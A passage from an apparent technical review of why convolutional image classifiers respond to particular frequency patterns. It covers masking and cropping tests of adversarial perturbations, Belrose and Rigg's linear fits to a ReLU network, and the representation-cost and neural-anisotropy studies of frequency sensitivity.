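For one of their two attacks, this was partly because the perturbation was already concentrated on the object. But they observed the same pattern with the fast gradient sign method, which changes pixels by the same amount across the image. They concluded that a network is locally linear in regions that contain an object it recognises and may be non-linear elsewhere. They attributed this to more units being on in such regions, so that the ReLUs let more of the perturbation through.

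The masking result is strong evidence against the global linear model, whose sensitive directions do not depend on where the object is. A local linear model would give the same result if changing background pixels hardly affected the score, because the corresponding entries of its Jacobian would be small. The result therefore does not show that the network responds non-linearly to the background.

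Cropping the attacked image to the object restored most of the accuracy. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 78.4% to 0.5% under attack, then rose to 78.0% after cropping. The crop moves and enlarges both the object and the perturbation. The network recognises objects at many positions and sizes, but the perturbation was tuned to a single position and size, so it loses most of its effect. An attacker who knows the crop can compute a new perturbation for it, so cropping is not a reliable defence.

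### Fitting one linear function to a whole data set

Regression can also produce a linear substitute for a network. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) calculated the linear and quadratic functions that best match a network's outputs on average over many inputs. They used a fully connected network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained on MNIST, so their results do not directly concern convolutional networks.

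The linear fit has a simple form if the inputs follow a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Its matrix is

W2PW1,

where P is a diagonal matrix containing the probability that each unit is on. The fit replaces the changing mask with its average. For the example network with independent standard normal inputs, each unit is on half the time, so the matrix is half of [0, 2], or [0, 1]. The global linear model therefore has the right direction but twice the best average slope. The function x2 explains 73% of the variance in the output.

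For MNIST, Belrose and Rigg used a mixture of ten such distributions, one per digit. The linear function's fit became much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps. The quadratic function's fit changed little between steps 500 and 1,000, and the function still explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training.

They then removed the linear function's leading singular directions from the test images. Removing four reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 input dimensions, reduced it to close to chance, although a person could still read the digits. The linear function therefore identified directions that the ReLU network depended on, even though its predictions of the network's output had become less accurate during training.

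Removing a direction is a different test from adding a small perturbation, because the change to an image depends on how much of that direction the image contains. Belrose and Rigg also do not compare the result with the effect of removing ten other directions. Removing the ten that account for most of the variation between digits, for example, might also affect the network a great deal.

### Training images and architecture as rival explanations

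Convolutional networks could be sensitive to particular waves because of the images they learn from. In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022), Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues derived this explanation from linear networks and tested it on networks with ReLUs. Their theory assumes weight decay (a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights), no biases, and wrap-around convolutions with filters as large as the image.

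For one layer trained with squared error, and images whose frequencies vary independently, the weight at each frequency is

τ/(τ + λ)

times its value without the penalty. Here τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With λ = 1, a frequency with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the network should become most sensitive there.

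Depth strengthens this effect. If L layers with one channel each multiply a frequency by v in total, the smallest possible sum of their squared weights is L|v|^(2/L). With one layer, a network that multiplies one frequency by 2 and a network that multiplies four frequencies by 1 both have a penalty of 4. With four layers, their penalties are 5.7 and 16, so training favours the single-frequency network.

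Godfrey and colleagues therefore predicted that a network's sensitivity would follow the frequencies of its training images, and that more layers or stronger weight decay would make the match closer. They measured the average derivative of the outputs along each wave. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with the lowest quarter of frequencies removed, to change the image statistics.

All three predictions held for plain convolutional networks that differed from the theory mainly by having ReLUs. Stronger weight decay also improved the match in Myrtle, a small practical network. VGG networks trained on unfiltered images were generally less sensitive to higher frequencies. Filtering the images changed this pattern, but the effect of depth was unclear.

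The filtering also affected residual networks, but depth and weight decay did not have the predicted effects. Stronger weight decay shifted these networks' sensitivity towards high frequencies. The training objective also affected sensitivity. AlexNets trained with a contrastive loss, which spreads the outputs for different images evenly over a sphere, were most sensitive to high frequencies even though their training images varied most at low ones.

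The theory also failed to predict that networks trained on images with the lowest frequencies filtered out would stay sensitive to those frequencies. In many cases this sensitivity was higher after training than before, so it was not simply left over from the random starting weights. Godfrey and colleagues consider ReLUs, small filters and pooling more likely causes. A ReLU mask could contribute by turning part of a slow wave into faster waves that later layers respond to.

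Godfrey and colleagues divided each sensitivity curve by its total before comparing them. Two networks could have the same normalised curve even if one was a hundred times more sensitive, so the experiments test the relative importance of frequencies, not the size of the response.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, instead looked for preferences that come from the architecture. They created data sets of noisy images in which the two classes differed only in the amount of one Fourier wave. A linear classifier can solve this task at any frequency, but VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 learned it well only for some frequencies. For others, they failed on new images despite classifying nearly all the training images correctly.

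Removing the pooling layers made performance much more even across frequencies. Pooling makes a network perform better at some frequencies than others because it weakens some waves and makes others indistinguishable. A linear model can represent both effects if the pooling takes averages.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the preferred directions without training by averaging the gradient times its transpose over many random sets of weights and taking the leading eigenvectors of the average. This resembles the earlier calculation of the best shared direction, but averages over networks instead of images. The directions differed between architectures and were not always single waves. Those of ResNet-18 combined many regularly spaced frequencies, which is consistent with aliasing in strided layers.

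These directions also mattered on real images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 so that the content of the most preferred directions swapped places with that of the least preferred. The rotation removes no information, and networks still fitted the training images, but they did much worse on the test images. These experiments concern what networks learn easily rather than how they respond to an attack, so they relate only indirectly to adversarial waves.

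The two papers seem to disagree about networks with random weights. Godfrey and colleagues found that most were about equally sensitive to all frequencies, with deeper VGGs and residual networks among the exceptions. But they averaged sensitivity over all waves with similar spacing, whatever their orientation, which could hide greater sensitivity to particular waves.

Neither architecture nor image statistics alone explains which waves a network is sensitive to. Filtering the training images changed these sensitivities even when the architecture stayed the same. Tsuzuku and Sato's fully connected networks learned from the same images as the convolutional ones but mostly did not share the latter's sensitivity to particular frequencies. A successful wave attack could therefore result from a combination of the training images, pooling and the symmetry of convolution, even in a network whose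 ReLUs make the global linear model inaccurate.
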